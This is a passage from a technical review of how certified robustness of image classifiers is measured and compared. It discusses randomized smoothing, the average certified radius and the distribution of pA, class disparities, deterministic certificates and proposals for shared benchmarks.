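They compared several training methods with plain training on noisy images to find out whether the metric had influenced those methods. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000, with certified accuracy in per cent. The last row shows a method they built to exploit the metric.

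| Training method | Average certified radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

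Every specialised method raised the average certified radius and lowered ordinary accuracy. These methods produced more images with pA close to 1, but also more with pA below one half, where the certified radius counts as zero. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each image influenced the network's parameters during training. With plain noise training, an easy image (pA above one half) had 0.45 times the influence of a hard one, compared with 4.28 times under CAT-RS.

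Their own method explicitly favours easy images. Partway through training, it discards images with a low pA, which on CIFAR-10 removed 9% of the training set at σ = 0.25 and 42% at σ = 1.0. It then trains more often on the images with the largest estimated radii, and searches for noise that still fools the network on easy images. The method had the highest average certified radius in the comparison at all three noise levels, but its lead is clear only at σ = 1.0 (0.844 against 0.815 for CAT-RS). At σ = 0.25, three repeated runs averaged 0.561, slightly below the 0.562 of CAT-RS.

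The same experiments also contain evidence that easy images can gain without hard ones losing. At σ = 0.25, discarding and reweighting without the noise search lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised certified accuracy by 3 to 6 points at the larger radii. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matched plain noise training at radius 0 and beat it at every other radius listed. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress, but object that a rising average cannot show whether a method helped most images or only those that were already easy. Their example is a face-recognition system that scores well while never learning some difficult faces.

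### The distribution of pA as a replacement

Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of pA over the test set, measured with a large N. The distribution gives the share of images whose pA is at least p, for every p from one half to 1. One model is better than another if its share is higher at every p. Here pA has to be the share of an image's noisy copies that get the correct label. If it were the share that get the most common label, a classifier that gives every image the same label would look perfect.

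At a fixed noise level, the distribution of pA contains the same information as the certified-accuracy curve, because a larger pA always gives a larger radius. Its advantage is that a reader can use it to calculate certified accuracy for a different number of samples without running the model again. Suppose a device can process only 100 copies of each image, with α = 0.01 and a noise level of 1.0. To certify a radius of 0.5, the correct label needs at least 81 of the 100 votes. For the network trained on easy images, pA is at least 0.81 on 31.6% of the test images, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 copies. A reader can also recover the distribution from a published curve.

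Comparing defences by the distribution often doesn't identify a single best method. On CIFAR-10, plain noise training ranked first for values of p up to about 0.65, and other methods did above that. This is less convenient than comparing single numbers, but the right choice depends on the radius the defender needs.

The average certified radius is still a useful summary. If a defender considers every attack budget from zero to the largest certifiable radius equally likely, the expected certified accuracy is the average certified radius divided by that largest radius. For CAT-RS at σ = 0.5, this is 0.757/1.91, or about 40%. The averages of two models can reasonably be compared if the models share the same σ, N, α and test images, and the curves are shown alongside. However, few defenders consider all budgets equally likely, and certified accuracy at a specific radius is more suitable for a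 defender who expects that budget.

The average certified radius is a much worse measure of robustness when it leaves out wrongly labelled images. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated it both ways on CIFAR-10. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, the average over only correctly labelled images rose steadily from 0.34 to 1.80, even though accuracy on the worst class fell to about 1%.

### Unequal effects on classes

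An average over the test set hides differences between classes as well as between images. Heavier noise widens the gap between the best and worst classes. In one example from Mohapatra and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier smoothed at σ = 1.00 labelled 68% of ships correctly but only 22% of cats.

To test whether training on noise was responsible, they also smoothed ordinary networks that had never trained on noisy images. Without smoothing, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes ranged from 78% to 96%. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 raised one class to 98% and reduced at least eight of the ten to zero, so the network must have given most noisy images the same label. Voting under noise can therefore create large differences between classes even without noisy training. However, this is an extreme case, since nobody would deploy an ordinary network under that much noise without a denoiser or retraining.

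These experiments date from 2021 and did not use diffusion models, so they do not show how much a good denoiser narrows the gap. The usual ImageNet tests are too small to measure this, because researchers typically certify 500 or 1,000 photographs from 1,000 classes, which is at most one per class on average. The full CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, enough to report certified accuracy for the worst class alongside the average.

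### What must match

Before comparing two certified accuracies, a reader should check the following:

- The norm, the radius and the pixel scale.
- The sampling budget N and the failure probability α.
- The noise level, and whether the scores come from one σ or from the best σ at each radius.
- The test images. At a certified accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 5 points with 100 images, 2 points with 500 and half a point with 10,000. Testing both defences on the same images makes the difference between them more reliable.
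- Ordinary accuracy, and whether abstentions count as errors.
- The size of the models and any extra training data.
- The computation for training and for each certificate, on the same hardware.

The guarantee must also be of the same type, since a marginal guarantee allows failures that a pointwise one does not.

The best-known ImageNet result of Carlini and colleagues, 71.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, is 14 percentage points above the best earlier defence. Both results use the same norm, radius and pixel scale, and with 1,000 test images the gap is far too large to be sampling error. But only their classifier was trained on additional images, and their two networks total 857 million parameters, compared with about 25 million for the usual ResNet-50.

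The later tests of DiffSmooth included a fairer comparison, in which a BEiT classifier trained on noisy images and used without a denoiser came within a point of 71.1%. Most of the 14-point lead therefore probably came from the classifier and its data. In this comparison, the denoiser is useful mainly because it makes retraining unnecessary.

Carlini and colleagues also write that their method outperforms specially trained models on ImageNet at radii up to 2. Their own table supports a clear lead at small radii but only a tie at 1.5 and 2.0. An ensemble method called DRT scores higher at both 1.5 (39.8% against 38.1%) and 2.0 (30.4% against 29.5%), though the differences are small enough to be chance.

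### Checking newer results

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the 2025 method that chooses σ per image achieved a certified accuracy of 45.3%, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method that also varies the noise level. This gain of about 6 points is the headline 15.6% improvement in relative terms. The comparison uses the same N and α. A certificate took 22.6 seconds with the new method, 20.2 with the earlier one and 14.1 with a fixed σ.

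The choice of baseline matters most in this comparison. A fixed σ of 0.5 with no fine-tuning scored 49.5% at the same radius, and it also beat the new method, which chooses σ for each image, at radii of 0.75 and 1.25. The new method's advantage appears at larger radii, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 was ahead at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 was ahead at radius 2.0. Finding the best noise level for each ImageNet training image also took about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards. These results favour a fixed σ for a defender who knows the attack budget.

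Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, with 54.6% against 51.9% for the best competing method in their table. Their figure comes from 500 images and has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The competing score was taken from another paper, which used different test conditions. In their favour, all four of their CIFAR-10 scores are listed with the same accuracy on unperturbed images, 75.2%, which suggests that the scores come from one noise level and describe a model that someone could deploy.

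Even the score of a single defence varies between papers. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues report 63.0% for diffusion denoised smoothing without fine-tuning, the 2025 rerun gives 57.0%, and Hedayatnia and colleagues report 45.2% with a smaller classifier, a ResNet-110. The rerun used a vision transformer of the same size as the original but only a tenth as many noisy copies. Applying the conversion described above to the original curve suggests that using fewer copies should lower the score by only about one point at this radius. The other five points must come from something else, perhaps a difference in the code or the trained classifier.

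### Certified and empirical scores

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the stated set. Certification misses some robust images, and attacks miss some failures. For one classifier and one perturbation set, therefore, apart from sampling error,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

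In the ImageNet tests of transformation certificates, these two bounds differed by one point for blur and about seven points for rotation.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, but neither bounds the robust accuracy of a different classifier. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, diffusion denoised smoothing has a certified accuracy of 63.0%, and DiffPure kept an accuracy of 79.5% under the attack by Lee and Kim. Although both defences use a diffusion model and the perturbation set is the same, these figures don't show which is more robust, because the true robust accuracy of DiffPure could be below 63% and that of denoised smoothing could be above 79.5%. To compare them, a tester would have to run the same strong attack on both.

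Certified accuracies for different perturbation sets are not directly comparable. A certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is not a lower bound on accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, which can move a CIFAR-10 image much further in ℓ2 distance. The deployed procedure also has to match the certified one, because a service that counts only 100 votes can fail inside the certified radius.

### Smoothing and deterministic certificates

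Some certificates involve no sampling, so they have no failure probability. Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. If a layer computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The label is certified if the lower limit of its score is above the upper limits of all the others. The limits are loose because the method treats related values as independent. For a − a, it would give a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Tighter versions, known as convex relaxations, keep track of some of these relations but require more computation.

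Other deterministic certificates use networks with a proven limit on how fast their scores can change as the input changes. If the top label's score leads by 1.0, and that lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, the predicted label cannot change within a radius of 0.5.

Cullen and colleagues compare the practical demands of these defences. Interval methods need only about one pass through the network, but that pass takes a lot of time and memory, and more of both for larger models. They also require changes to training and work only with certain architectures. Networks with a built-in limit can be ten times faster to certify than smoothed ones, but they often give smaller radii and also restrict the architecture. Smoothing needs thousands of passes, but only enough memory to run the model, and the passes can be split across any number of graphics cards.

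In the ImageNet comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, smoothing reached 56.1% certified accuracy with 2,000 passes per image, and a 2023 network with a built-in Lipschitz bound reached 35.0% with one. The networks differ, so the 21-point gap does not isolate the effect of the certification method. A service that had to certify every image in real time might still prefer the single-pass network.

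The choice of norm also affects the comparison. Interval methods suit ℓ∞ directly because an ℓ∞ ball is exactly a range of allowed values for each pixel. The ℓ∞ radius from smoothing shrinks as images get larger, but an ℓ2 benchmark would favour smoothing.

### Proposals for shared benchmarks

Cullen and colleagues want researchers to report memory use, running time and how well the work divides among processors, so that users can judge whether a method suits their equipment. Whether a test is feasible can depend on these details. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and vision transformer of Carlini and colleagues process 825 images per second on one data-centre graphics card. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies therefore takes two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes 14 days for each noise level.

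One proposed model for comparing certified defences is VNN-COMP, an international competition for tools that verify neural networks. It provides shared code and a prescribed computing environment, and compares both success rates and running times. It covers methods related to interval bounds but leaves out smoothing and networks with a built-in limit. A competition that included all three would have to decide how to treat a small failure probability, and whether to limit total computation or elapsed time. Smoothing would do much better under a limit on elapsed time, because it can use many processors at once.

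Nearly all the results come from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Cullen and colleagues doubt that rankings on these datasets carry over to other uses. They suggest instance space analysis, which maps the characteristics of test cases to show which kinds a dataset lacks and can help researchers create new ones. They also want researchers to put radii in context, because a radius of 2 means little until the user knows whether other clean images lie within that distance.

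Finally, they recommend a common software library modelled on OpenDP, an open project for differential privacy whose contributors check both code and proofs. Shared code would make it easier to trace discrepancies like the unexplained five-point gap between the two scores for diffusion denoised smoothing. Even without a shared library, anyone who certifies a test set could publish the vote counts they already have for every image, along with σ, N and the list of images. Others could then recompute the curve for any α.
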